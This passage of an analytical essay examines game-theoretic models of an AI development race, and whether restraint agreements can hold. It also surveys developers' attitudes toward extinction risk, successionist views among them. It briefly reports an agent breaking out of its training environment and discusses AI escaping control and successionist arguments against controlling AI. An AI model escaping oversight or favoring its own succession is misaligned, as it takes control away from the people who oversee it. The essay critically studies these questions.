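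Manheim claims only that his statement would shift incentives at least marginally and could reinforce other agreements. But it is hard to reconcile with some of those agreements. An AI that decides who broke a treaty and takes away their gains is exercising power over people, and Altman and Brockman want limits on superintelligence so that people keep that power. A developer who took their proposal seriously might train its models never to punish treaty violators in the way Manheim hopes they will.

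## The view that rational developers race anyway

An agreement to hold back can collapse even if every party fears the disaster and reasons well. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that two such parties will race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). Tan also argues that a worse disaster would not slow them down, because neither can escape it by staying out of the race.

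### How the disaster drops out

Tan's players are two states, each able to deploy AGI. Whichever goes first is the leader and the other is the follower. V is the value of an AGI that works as intended, I is what the leader spends, and π is the chance that the AGI turns out to be safe. If it doesn't, each side suffers a loss of D. The follower gets a share k of the prize, which in Tan's main case is 0. The expected payoffs are:

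Leader: (1 − k)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: kπV − (1 − π)D

A state prefers to lead once the first line is larger than the second. The term (1 − π)D appears in both, so it disappears when we subtract one from the other. That leaves the value of the prize above which a state would rather deploy than follow:

V* = I / ((1 − 2k)π)

The size of the disaster is not in the formula. Tan compares this with a nuclear standoff, where π is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, V is what the attacker would gain and D is the damage from retaliation. A state that doesn't strike suffers no retaliation, so waiting is worth 0. The attacker's threshold is then:

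V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With invented values of I = 1, π = 0.8 and k = 0, the two thresholds are:

| Loss from disaster | Prize needed to deploy AGI | Prize needed to launch a first strike |
|---|---|---|
| D = 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| D = 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 |

Suppose the AGI prize is worth 3 and D is 100. Deploying is worth 2.4 − 20 − 1, or −18.6, and following is worth −20. Each state therefore tries to deploy first, although both would be far better off if neither deployed. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from 1.25 to 3.75 when D is 10, and from 1.25 to 26.25 when D is 100. A worse disaster doesn't change the minimum prize at which states deploy, but it widens the range of prizes for which they deploy at an expected loss.

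Tan describes the follower as losing its sovereignty, but in the equations a safe defeat has a payoff of 0, no worse than if nobody had built anything. If domination counted as a loss, the threshold would be even lower.

### Whether waiting helps

The result depends on Tan's explicit assumption that a player's waiting "has no impact on the likelihood of global catastrophe". The equations compare leading with following when somebody deploys, and leave out the possibility that both states keep waiting.

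A small change, which is not in Tan's paper, shows how much this matters. Let w be the chance that the rival deploys if this state does not. If the rival holds back too, nobody deploys and the payoff is 0. With k at 0, the threshold becomes:

V* = (I + (1 − w)(1 − π)D) / π

This formula reduces to Tan's result for AGI when w is 1 and to the nuclear formula when w is 0. At w = 0.5, the thresholds are 2.5 for the smaller disaster and 13.75 for the larger one. At w = 0.9, they are 1.5 and 3.75, so even a one-in-ten chance that the rival would hold back makes the size of the disaster matter again. The disagreement is therefore about how certain a state can be that its rival will go ahead.

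Waiting can also make AGI safer. Tan assumes that π rises with research time τ as π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the rate of learning. If λ were 0.2 per year and both sides waited, extending research from eight years to ten would cut the risk from about 20% to about 14%. This benefit doesn't affect the threshold because Tan gives the leader and the follower the same τ.

Tan defends the paper on the grounds that it models a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. That seems a fair description of a final sprint between two states that each have a finished system. It fits the years before that less well, because a developer can still slow down then and see what the other does.

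The risk of disaster also affects the threshold again if a state thinks its own AGI would be more or less safe than its rival's. Suppose the state's own π is still 0.8 and D is still 10. If the state puts its rival's π at 0.7, Tan's formula gives a threshold of 0, so the state would deploy for a prize worth nothing, just to keep the rival from going first. If it puts the rival's π at 0.9, the threshold rises to 2.5. Fear of disaster therefore gives a state a reason to hurry if it trusts its own AGI more than its rival's, and a reason to wait if it trusts its rival's more. Tan gives Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of companies whose leaders have justified moving fast by claiming to be more careful than their rivals.

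Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would not slow the race, because it would only raise estimates of D. By the calculation above, this holds only while each side is sure the other will continue. OpenAI's pause in September 2026, after an agent broke out of its training environment, is a weak counterexample, since the pause was short and OpenAI was stopping training rather than giving up a finished system.

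### If the loser survives or the leader can slow down

Developers also have less reason to race if coming second is tolerable. With the same numbers, the threshold for deploying AGI rises from 1.25 to 2.5 if the follower gets a quarter of the prize, and to 6.25 if it gets 40%. With an equal split, no prize is big enough to make going first worthwhile. To close the suicide region, the follower's share must be 40% when D is 10 and about 49% when D is 100. Tan suggests a treaty to share the profits of AGI, but a winner with overwhelming power might break it, just as it might break a promise not to trample its rivals.

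Tan also proposes that developers put down a deposit, which they lose if they deploy without a safety certificate, because a cost that only the leader pays does not cancel out either.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Tan because they make a different assumption about waiting. In their model, each of two states either races, with a 15% chance that its AI escapes control, or pauses to make its AI safe. A state that pauses slows down but can still win, and if it does, there is no disaster. One state's caution therefore lowers the danger for both.

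They measure C, the cost of losing control, as a multiple of the value of winning safely. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with fairly little technological uncertainty, their formulas give these results:

- Below a C of about 1.6, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause.
- Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, because even against a racing rival it still has an 18% chance of winning safely.

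If the loser keeps half the value of the prize, the two boundaries fall to about 0.3 and 3.9. A disaster only slightly worse than losing the prize could then make a mutual pause stable. However, it is optimistic to assume that a pausing state's AI carries no risk, and pausing would be less attractive if it improved safety by less.

The same formulas apply when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win nine times in ten if both raced. It will pause once C is above about 1, whatever the laggard does. The laggard will keep racing until C reaches about 3.7, because the leader's pause raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10% to 33%. A big lead therefore gives the leader reason to slow down, but the less careful side may then build the first superintelligence.

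Tan thinks the leader could hold off racing and wait until the prize justified the risk, if monitoring can prove that the laggard is far from deploying anything. Later, the same monitoring could do harm, because a laggard that saw the leader about to finish might rush out an unsafe system.

### When more information raises the danger

The worry about monitoring goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models a race to build AI between teams of differing capability. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to its safety level; otherwise there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

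Suppose every team knows that the leader is 0.3 ahead of the next team, and that the enmity, e, is 1, meaning each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up will choose just under 0.2 and win, because an almost 20% chance of success is better than none. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where the runner-up could win only by taking no precautions. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a narrow lead is very dangerous when enmity is high and both teams know the size of the lead.

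The table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to two teams. In the middle column, enmity is 1 and capability ranges from 0 to 2, so capability matters more than cutting corners. In the last column, enmity is 0.5 and capability ranges only from 0 to 0.5.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, high enmity and skill | Chance of disaster, lower enmity and skill |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 50% |
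| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In both cases, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, and Armstrong and colleagues found that this always holds. Whether it is safer for teams to keep their capabilities secret or publish them depends on the setting. Under secrecy, teams that know they are weak take big risks, and when skill counts for little, one of them is quite likely to win. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close contests. Adding teams can also raise the risk. With no information, the risk in the middle column is 0 with two teams and 60% with five.

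The teams in the model have no way to make agreements, so this result is not an argument against inspections carried out under one. Those inspections would need to show that a rival is complying, but a single visit to a data centre might also reveal how close the rival is to finishing, which is the harmful information in the model. Katzke and Futerman discuss a similar difficulty in ordinary arms control, where governments often refuse inspections that would expose military secrets. They are hopeful about inspections for superintelligence because they expect a project to build it to look different from civilian AI work and to be separate from the rest of the economy. That separation is hard to reconcile with today's companies, which build their most advanced models with the same staff and chips that serve their customers.

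### Two games and the beliefs that separate them

People who think a race is inevitable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always the better choice. Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each will hunt the stag if he expects the other to, and will otherwise go after a hare.

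*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a single model that can produce both games. Two countries choose between a normal pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. One of them will certainly get AGI first. If either speeds up, both bear c, the expected harm from a catastrophe.

The tables use invented numbers. Getting AGI first is worth 10 and second is worth 2, and a country that speeds up alone has a 75% chance of being first. Each cell gives A's expected payoff and then B's. With c at 1, the result is a prisoner's dilemma:

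| | B keeps a normal pace | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps a normal pace** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **A speeds up** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

With c at 4, it is a stag hunt:

| | B keeps a normal pace | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps a normal pace** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **A speeds up** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the first table, A gains by speeding up whatever B does, while in the second it gains only if B speeds up too. This change happens when c exceeds the expected gain from speeding up alone. That gain is 2 here, because speeding up alone raises a country's chance of being first by 25 percentage points, and being first is worth 8 more than being second.

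A country's view of its rival can therefore turn one game into the other even if the danger stays the same. If the country believed that the rival would treat the loser well, so that second place was worth 8, it would gain only 0.5 by speeding up alone, and even a shared loss of 1 would produce a stag hunt. Believing that a small lead would not give the rival lasting control has the same effect.

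In a stag hunt, the outcome depends on what each country expects its rival to do, though these expectations do not change which game the two are in. With these numbers, keeping a normal pace is better if the chance that the rival does the same is above 2/c. That threshold is one in two when c is 4, and one in five when c is 10. The worse the disaster, the less a country has to trust its rival before holding back makes sense. If a country is certain that its rival will speed up, no value of c is high enough to make holding back the better choice, which is Tan's result again.

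Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, so each can punish the other for speeding up by speeding up itself in later rounds. This works best while AGI seems far off, because the threat is empty if there may be no later round. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and proliferation, and concludes that they could create conditions for cooperation.

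A forum post from August 2026, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, assumes that if both sides pause, nobody builds superintelligence. The game then becomes a stag hunt once the probability of disaster passes a threshold that depends only on how bad disaster is relative to how good winning is. The threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect the threshold, since nobody loses if nobody builds.

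One reader of the post replied that the prize could seem much larger to an individual decision-maker, because superintelligence might let them live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. If winning looked as good as the disaster looked bad, the risk would have to pass 50% before a mutual pause was stable. Two leaders who agree on the risk can therefore have different incentives to race if they value winning differently.

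### Whether racing defeats the racer

Katzke and Futerman think that a state which raced and won might still not get what it wanted. For superintelligence to be militarily decisive, as supporters of a race assume, AI would probably have to improve so suddenly that rivals had no time to catch up or intervene. But sudden improvement would also leave little time to develop methods of control, and a system that could defeat any army could defeat the army of the state that built it. Even if the system obeyed, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own government, so a democracy that raced to protect itself from a dictatorship might become one.

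Their paper also gives an example that favors racing. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build, which it considers just as bad, whether or not China keeps control. A government concerned only with survival would build unless the chance of China building fell below 10%. Racing is self-defeating only if holding back is safer, so the argument still needs some assurance that the rival will hold back too. Katzke and Futerman look to verification for that assurance because they doubt that any promise could be strong enough when a state's survival is at stake.

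Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, at first accept most of the case for racing and then revise the payoffs. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, including war and misuse, which would remain even if engineers learned to make AI do what its users intend. A race also gives researchers less time to study each model, and a safety test is of little use to a developer who is under too much competitive pressure to stop when a model fails it.

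However, lowering that number does not remove the incentive to race. Racing still gives 4 instead of 3 against a cautious rival, and 1 instead of 0 against a racing one. Describing how terrible a mutual race would be is therefore not enough to show that a state should avoid it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change the incentive only when they reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. They argue that the leader might not gain lasting dominance, since rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. Racing and restraint then have equal value against a cautious rival, and a slightly more optimistic leader would still race. They add that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, and including that would strengthen their case.

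Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that a state that starts racing can cause the race it feared by convincing its rival that restraint is hopeless. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the same concern to US policy in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They warn that a country that races could be overtaken, set off a war or lose control of its own AI. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so the United States should improve safety, alone if necessary, and avoid provoking China.

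If they are right about China, w in the adapted version of Tan's formula is well below 1 and a larger disaster does deter. Mazarr's reading that Chinese officials expect a gradual competition also suggests this. Neither reading establishes what China would do if it saw an American project close to success, which is when Tan's assumption would be most plausible.

Most of these models describe two states, and companies differ from states in ways that make coordination easier in some respects and harder in others. A company that comes second usually survives and may still make money, which makes a stag hunt more likely, where each developer does best by cooperating if the others do too. But there are more than two frontier developers, and each has to worry about the least cautious of the others.

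All the models also assume that both sides suffer equally from a disaster. Suppose that in the second payoff table B doesn't count the disaster as a loss, so that c is 4 for A and 0 for B. B then gains 2 by speeding up, whatever A does. If A knows this, it speeds up too, and the stag hunt ends in a race that both would have avoided if B had shared A's fear. If A only suspects this, the outcome depends on how bad A thinks the disaster would be. If c is 10 for A, holding back remains the better choice as long as A thinks the chance that B will also hold back is more than one in five.

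## The view that some developers accept catastrophe

A developer deciding whether to hold back needs some idea of how many rivals would not mind a catastrophe. People who work on AI have said startling things about human extinction for different reasons. Besides successionists and fatalists, they include gamblers, who see a large risk but think the prize is worth it, and optimists, who think the risk is negligible and so don't believe they are accepting a catastrophe. As the example in the first section showed, all four groups might go ahead in the same circumstances, but different evidence would change each group's mind.

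### Replacing humanity

The most distinguished successionist is Richard Sutton, who pioneered reinforcement learning and won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that power will pass to AI or to people augmented by it. His reasons were that no government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

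The first step assumes that people will fail to coordinate. If states and companies agreed not to build superintelligence and kept their word, the third step would be false for as long as the agreement lasted. Sutton's argument therefore cannot show that mutual restraint is hopeless, because it assumes from the start that there will be none.

Sutton treats whether succession would be good as a separate question. He told Patel that both good and bad outcomes were possible, and that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". In *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Rifat describes a 2023 talk in which Sutton proposed treating some advanced AI systems more like citizens than tools, and argued that keeping powerful ones as slaves would be unethical. If an AI can have interests, its makers may have no right to control it forever. It does not follow that anyone should die, since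 humans and AIs can both be free.

Sutton has gone further. In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore reports on a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David Price, who interviewed Sutton. Sutton told Price that there was nothing sacred about humanity. If people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK" for them to give way.

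Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants developers to aim for a "worthy successor" to humanity. Sigal Samuel heard him make the case at an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 and describes it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He suggests that if AI could carry the flame much further and have far better experiences than ours, we should let it. The argument appeals to people who already think what matters morally is the capacity for experience, whatever species has it.

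Samuel replies that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us." A successionist could answer that a conscious AI would be valuable to itself too. That gives people a reason to treat such an AI well, but showing that they should make way for it takes a further argument. Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, objects that most people want their children to inherit the future, so anyone who wanted to replace humanity would have to use force or trickery.

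The word "worthy" sets a condition, and many successionists set similar ones. If the AI that replaced us had no experiences, what Faggella wants to preserve would be lost. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander says he would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were conscious, clearly distinct individuals, and interested in things like art and philosophy. A system that escaped its developer's control might meet none of these conditions, so a successionist can fear losing control of AI as much as anyone else.

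The example from the first section can include such a condition. The prize was worth 10, a disaster −100, and the chance of disaster was one in five. Suppose a successionist values a takeover by a worthy AI at +20 and a takeover by any other AI at −100. If v is the chance that an AI that takes over is worthy, going ahead has an expected value of 24v − 12, so this successionist holds back unless v is above one half. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that evidence about AI consciousness could restrain some people whom evidence about the danger would not.

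Sutton might stay out of an agreement for a different reason. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he urges people to avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety" and to seek decentralised cooperation. Someone could refuse to sign a treaty because of that political view and still hate the idea of extinction.

The evidence about Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is second-hand at best. Landymore cites Price's essay, which cites *Life 3.0*, a 2017 book by the physicist Max Tegmark. Tegmark recalls that at a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015, Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Vox repeats the well-known story that Page accused Musk of "speciesism" for disagreeing. In Tegmark's summary of his position, Page also expected the outcome to be almost certainly good if people let digital minds be free. This does not amount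 to saying that a bad outcome would be acceptable.

### Going ahead because others will

In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (November 2026) describes a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the big companies. He expects a superintelligence, "which we cannot stop at this point," to rule over humanity permanently. He calls this "not my preferred outcome", though better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. Unlike a successionist, he regards the disaster as a terrible loss, but he keeps building AI because he does not think he could prevent it by stopping.

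For one engineer, this argument is fairly strong. A company can replace an engineer who resigns, and even a whole company that stops may only give its rivals a lead of a few months. The engineer would be making a certain sacrifice for a tiny benefit, and might be able to make the work a little safer by staying. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded the AI company Mechanize, apply the same reasoning to everyone. In a passage that Kulveit quotes, they argue that people can either speed the revolution up or leave others to start it.

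But each fatalist is one of the "others" whom the rest expect to go ahead. If a thousand people continue because each is replaceable, each is right about their own contribution, but the work continues because of all of them together. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares this attitude, combined with commercial pressure, to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks it helps to explain what AI companies do but does not excuse it. He illustrates the attitude with OpenAI's Sam Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible".

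Fatalists also tend to confuse whether something will happen with when it will happen. Sutton's four steps could all be true over a century, and people could still decide what happens in the next five years. If extra time for safety research makes superintelligence less dangerous, delay lowers the risk even if somebody is certain to build it eventually.

### Taking the odds

The leaders of several frontier developers have said that the risk is large. In 2023 Altman repeatedly described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", according to Häggström. That May, Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Amodei and Musk have also given figures for the risk, and researchers have answered similar questions in surveys. *Nuclear-level catastrophe* (dw2 blog, 2023) describes a survey of language AI researchers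 who had each published at least two papers in the previous three years. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a larger group of people who had published at leading AI conferences and in journals, and asked each question about extinction to part of the sample.

| Who | When | What the figure refers to | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2023 | AI going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation | 10–25% |
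| Elon Musk, xAI | February 2025 | "Annihilation" | 20% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | Things going "really, really badly" | 25% |
| 327 researchers in language AI | May–June 2022 | AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century on the level of all-out nuclear war | 36% agreed |
| 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | Chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |

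The figures measure different things. AI could go really badly without causing human extinction, and a researcher who finds a catastrophe plausible may still think it very unlikely. All of the figures predate the rapid advances of 2026, and both surveys are several years old. Amodei, who has since rejected the comparison with rolling dice, might not give a single number today.

These leaders could state the same risk and carry on whether they hardly minded extinction or were trying to prevent it, so their values can't be inferred from those two facts. If the only alternative were a world without advanced AI, going ahead at a 25% risk would make sense only for someone who thought disaster less than three times as bad as success was good. Most people would find that monstrous. But Amodei has never thought that this was the alternative. A leader who expects a less careful rival to run a 30%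 risk can go ahead at 25% and believe that it makes everyone safer.

A rational person could accept a substantial risk even without rivals. One argument for doing so is that AI might protect humanity from other dangers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this argument in 2023 when he introduced the "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction that someone would accept in exchange for advanced AI. Häggström reports that Aaronson put his own at 2%.

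Suppose that without AI, other dangers have a 10% chance of ending humanity, and that AI would halve it. Building AI then lowers the total risk if the risk from AI itself is below about 5%. A 25% risk from AI could not be justified this way unless the other dangers exceeded 25%, even if AI removed all of them. Aaronson's argument therefore supports accepting a risk like his own much better than one like Amodei's.

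The other argument can justify taking a far higher risk. Everyone now alive will die without an enormous advance in medicine, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who needs it. Someone with 40 years left might think that a safe superintelligence would let them live for 1,000. If they care only about the length of their own life, going ahead increases their expected lifespan at any risk of immediate death below 96%.

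However, the patient may do better to postpone the operation. Suppose that waiting ten years would cut the risk from 25% to 5%, and that the patient has a 15% chance of dying in the meantime. Going ahead now gives an expected 750 years, while waiting gives about 808, plus the decade itself. A patient with a 50% chance of dying within ten years would do better to go ahead, since waiting gives only about 475. The old and the ill therefore have more reason to hurry than the young, and the choice of date favors one group over the other. Including future generations strengthens the case for waiting, since they would lose everything in a disaster and very little from a delay.

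### Gambling with other people's lives

Häggström asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest relatives as a bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström points out that the driver at least asked, whereas Altman has asked few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whose lives could depend on his decisions.

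The first atomic test is a precedent. Three physicists examined whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and found it very unlikely, but in their report they still called further work on the subject "highly desirable". The test went ahead in July 1945, and no one consulted the rest of the world.

Häggström asks that companies get collective consent before exposing people to such a risk, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He does not require each person's consent, because giving everyone a veto would stop almost any project that affects many people, and with it most of the technological progress that has made the world richer. He thinks the companies have nothing like collective consent at present, and that they would need it even if their plans succeeded, because success would transform everyone's work and society.

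A gambler could reply that delay also imposes a risk without consent, since people will die of diseases that AI might have cured. The reply has some force, and even an election in the United States would leave out most of the people at stake. But a society can reverse a decision to wait, while extinction is permanent. The gambler's reply is a reason to ask the sick as well as the healthy what they would prefer, but it does not give a company the right to answer for them.

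Häggström also shows why a personal limit like Aaronson's is a poor guide for a company. If a 2% risk of extinction is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for the next, and for each rival's models too. If the risks are independent, the chance of extinction passes 50% at the 35th release. Even a one-in-a-million risk to eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström takes that figure seriously but doesn't consider it decisive, because philosophers still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by vast losses. He gives no limit of his own, but he judges the present risk to be well into double digits and thinks developers should have to demonstrate otherwise before releasing a model.

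### Seeing little danger

The ethics of the gamble hardly comes up for people who think the risk is negligible. Their best argument is that earlier predictions of disaster failed. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* calls the existential threat "nonsense with no basis in fact" and the latest in a series of panics, noting that a magazine announced an age of famine in 1964 but an age of obesity followed. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes a similar case from failed predictions about nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. When so many confident warnings have been wrong, a new one deserves a good deal of suspicion.

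The record of failed predictions is less reassuring than it looks, though. If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to check it, so every such prediction that anyone can check must have failed. People also helped prevent some of the predicted disasters, as plant breeders did with famine. Palladium accepts that people should judge each prediction's reasoning separately.

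Doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe may well be common. In a 2022 survey of language researchers, conducted before ChatGPT's release, nearly two-thirds did not agree that an AI catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, a frontier developer, called talk of an existential threat "complete B.S." LeCun has since left, and Meta's chief scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026.

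One person can hold several of these attitudes at once. Sutton thinks succession is inevitable and potentially good, and in BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”* he calls concerns about the dangers of AI "overblown". He also thinks change should be voluntary, so he would have a reason to object if he came to believe that AI was likely to kill people against their will.

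### How common these attitudes are

Estimates of the number of successionists come from people's impressions of those they have met. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, told Price that many AI researchers regard favouring people over AI as a "mind virus". According to Landymore, Lanier added that the number who think this is small, but that "they happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". The AI researcher Andrew Critch recalled that more than 5% of the AI professionals he had talked to about extinction thought it morally okay, and about another 5% thought it would be good. Critch was relying on memory, and people who discuss extinction with a safety researcher are not a random sample.

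*Why I am not a successionist* reports an impression that a large fraction of the AI safety community would endorse replacing humanity with a sufficiently advanced and aligned AI. If so, this view may be common among some of the people who worry most about losing control of AI. As developers, they would presumably be cautious, since they would reject nearly every AI anyone could build soon as a replacement.

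Samuel's investigation is the most detailed evidence, but it supports less than its headline suggests. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence US AI policy attended the symposium, though attending did not mean agreeing. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went to argue that AI should remain a tool. Some guests were transhumanists, who want to use technology to change the human species and hope that some version of it will survive. A biologist wanted people to merge with AI and expected only a select group to survive.

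Samuel does report one clear case, a researcher from a major AI company who said that it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI systems learn from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. "So on the cosmic level," he said, "I'm okay with it." Samuel could name only the keynote speakers, so readers cannot tell how senior the researcher is. According to Vox, successionism "is not a fringe view", but Faggella told Carson that this was "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Both could be right if the view is rare in general and more common among people with influence over AI, which is also Lanier's impression.

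Much of the public talk is meant to recruit or provoke. Faggella is recruiting. In *Benjamin Bratton*, he introduces a podcast on which he asks leaders in technology, policy and research how to "define and create a worthy successor". He told the symposium that he wanted to consider "unpolite, uncouth" possibilities, and shocking people is a good way to attract an audience. Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, a movement for faster AI development, has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Altman once posted to him, "you cannot outaccelerate me." The post reads as banter between people who enjoy provoking others, and it would be rash to infer anything about extinction from it.

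A leader who did prefer AI to humanity would have good reason to keep quiet, because the company could lose staff, customers and the goodwill of governments if he said so. Silence is therefore also weak evidence of what a leader believes. Even a head of state's words can be a poor guide to what he will do, as with Mao's remark about losing half of humanity.

Stated estimates of risk are also hard to interpret. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that if industry leaders really believed that their current or next systems might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres immediately. They may not have done so because they do not believe it, because they expect the danger to come later, or because they think that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

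Kulveit suggests that the beliefs may be a form of comfort. Someone who helps to build a technology that might end humanity faces a painful conflict, and will be drawn to any idea that makes the builder a hero. Kulveit considers successionism a less common way to resolve the conflict than believing that the risk is low or that good people should build AI first. A reader objected that one should answer opponents' arguments before explaining them away psychologically, and that the same method would work against people who worry about AI safety. The objection is fair if the question is who is right, but the suggestion is still useful for predicting behaviour. If developers adopted these beliefs to justify work they were already doing, losing the beliefs might not make them stop.

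Neither survey asked respondents whether they would go ahead at the odds they gave. A better survey would ask what probability of extinction would make them stop if every rival stopped too, and what probability would make them stop alone. Fatalists would give a much lower answer to the first question than to the second, while gamblers would give a high answer to both. A successionist might not stop at any probability, or might ask what kind of AI would be left.

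There is no public evidence that anyone who prefers human extinction runs a frontier developer. Sutton now helps run a company, Oak Lab. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reported in July that Sutton had left John Carmack's company, Keen, to build an AI that learns in real time. But in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, his co-founder Javed says Oak Lab will start small and grow to perhaps "a handful or two or three" people. When an interviewer asked whether humans would become irrelevant if Oak Lab succeeded, Sutton answered, "I don't think that's true at all."

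Page is a more serious candidate because of his position. He stopped running Google's parent company in 2019, but he and his co-founder Sergey Brin together kept a majority of its shareholder votes. However, the public knows his view only from Tegmark's summary of an argument at a party more than ten years ago.

Among the leaders of frontier developers, Musk has perhaps come closest to saying that he accepts catastrophe. At the launch of a new model in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. That sounds more like resignation than preference, and Musk had taken humanity's side against Page.

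Häggström considers the companies' conduct morally impermissible, but he does not accuse their leaders of wanting extinction either. He offers four explanations for their conduct: the belief that someone else will build superintelligence anyway, each company's belief that it should get there first, overconfidence about solving the safety problem in time, and commercial incentives. If he is right, the leaders mostly fear the disaster, and two of these explanations would be much weaker if rivals verifiably held back. The only person at a major AI company whom Samuel quotes as accepting human extinction is the unnamed researcher, who was speaking over drinks on a hotel balcony. Her account does not show what he is in a position to do.

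## Whether one willing developer could act on its own

Even if very few developers accept catastrophe, one may be enough to cause it. Suppose that each of n developers is able to build a dangerous AI, and that each goes ahead with probability p, whatever the others do. They all hold back with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 2%, the chance of at least one reckless developer is about 10% for 5 developers and 64% for 50. To keep it at 10% with 50 developers, p would have to be about 0.2%. So two people who agree that recklessness is rare can still disagree about whether an agreement would hold, because one expects five capable developers and the other expects fifty. The number of capable developers depends largely on how fast the cost of building dangerous AI falls.

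### Well-meaning holdouts

A developer could hold out even if it cares about preventing disaster. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and where any member can take a step that affects the rest. Each member estimates the value of the step, and some overestimate it. If they all act on their own judgement, the step happens more often than it should, because one member who overestimates its value is enough. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner has often paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

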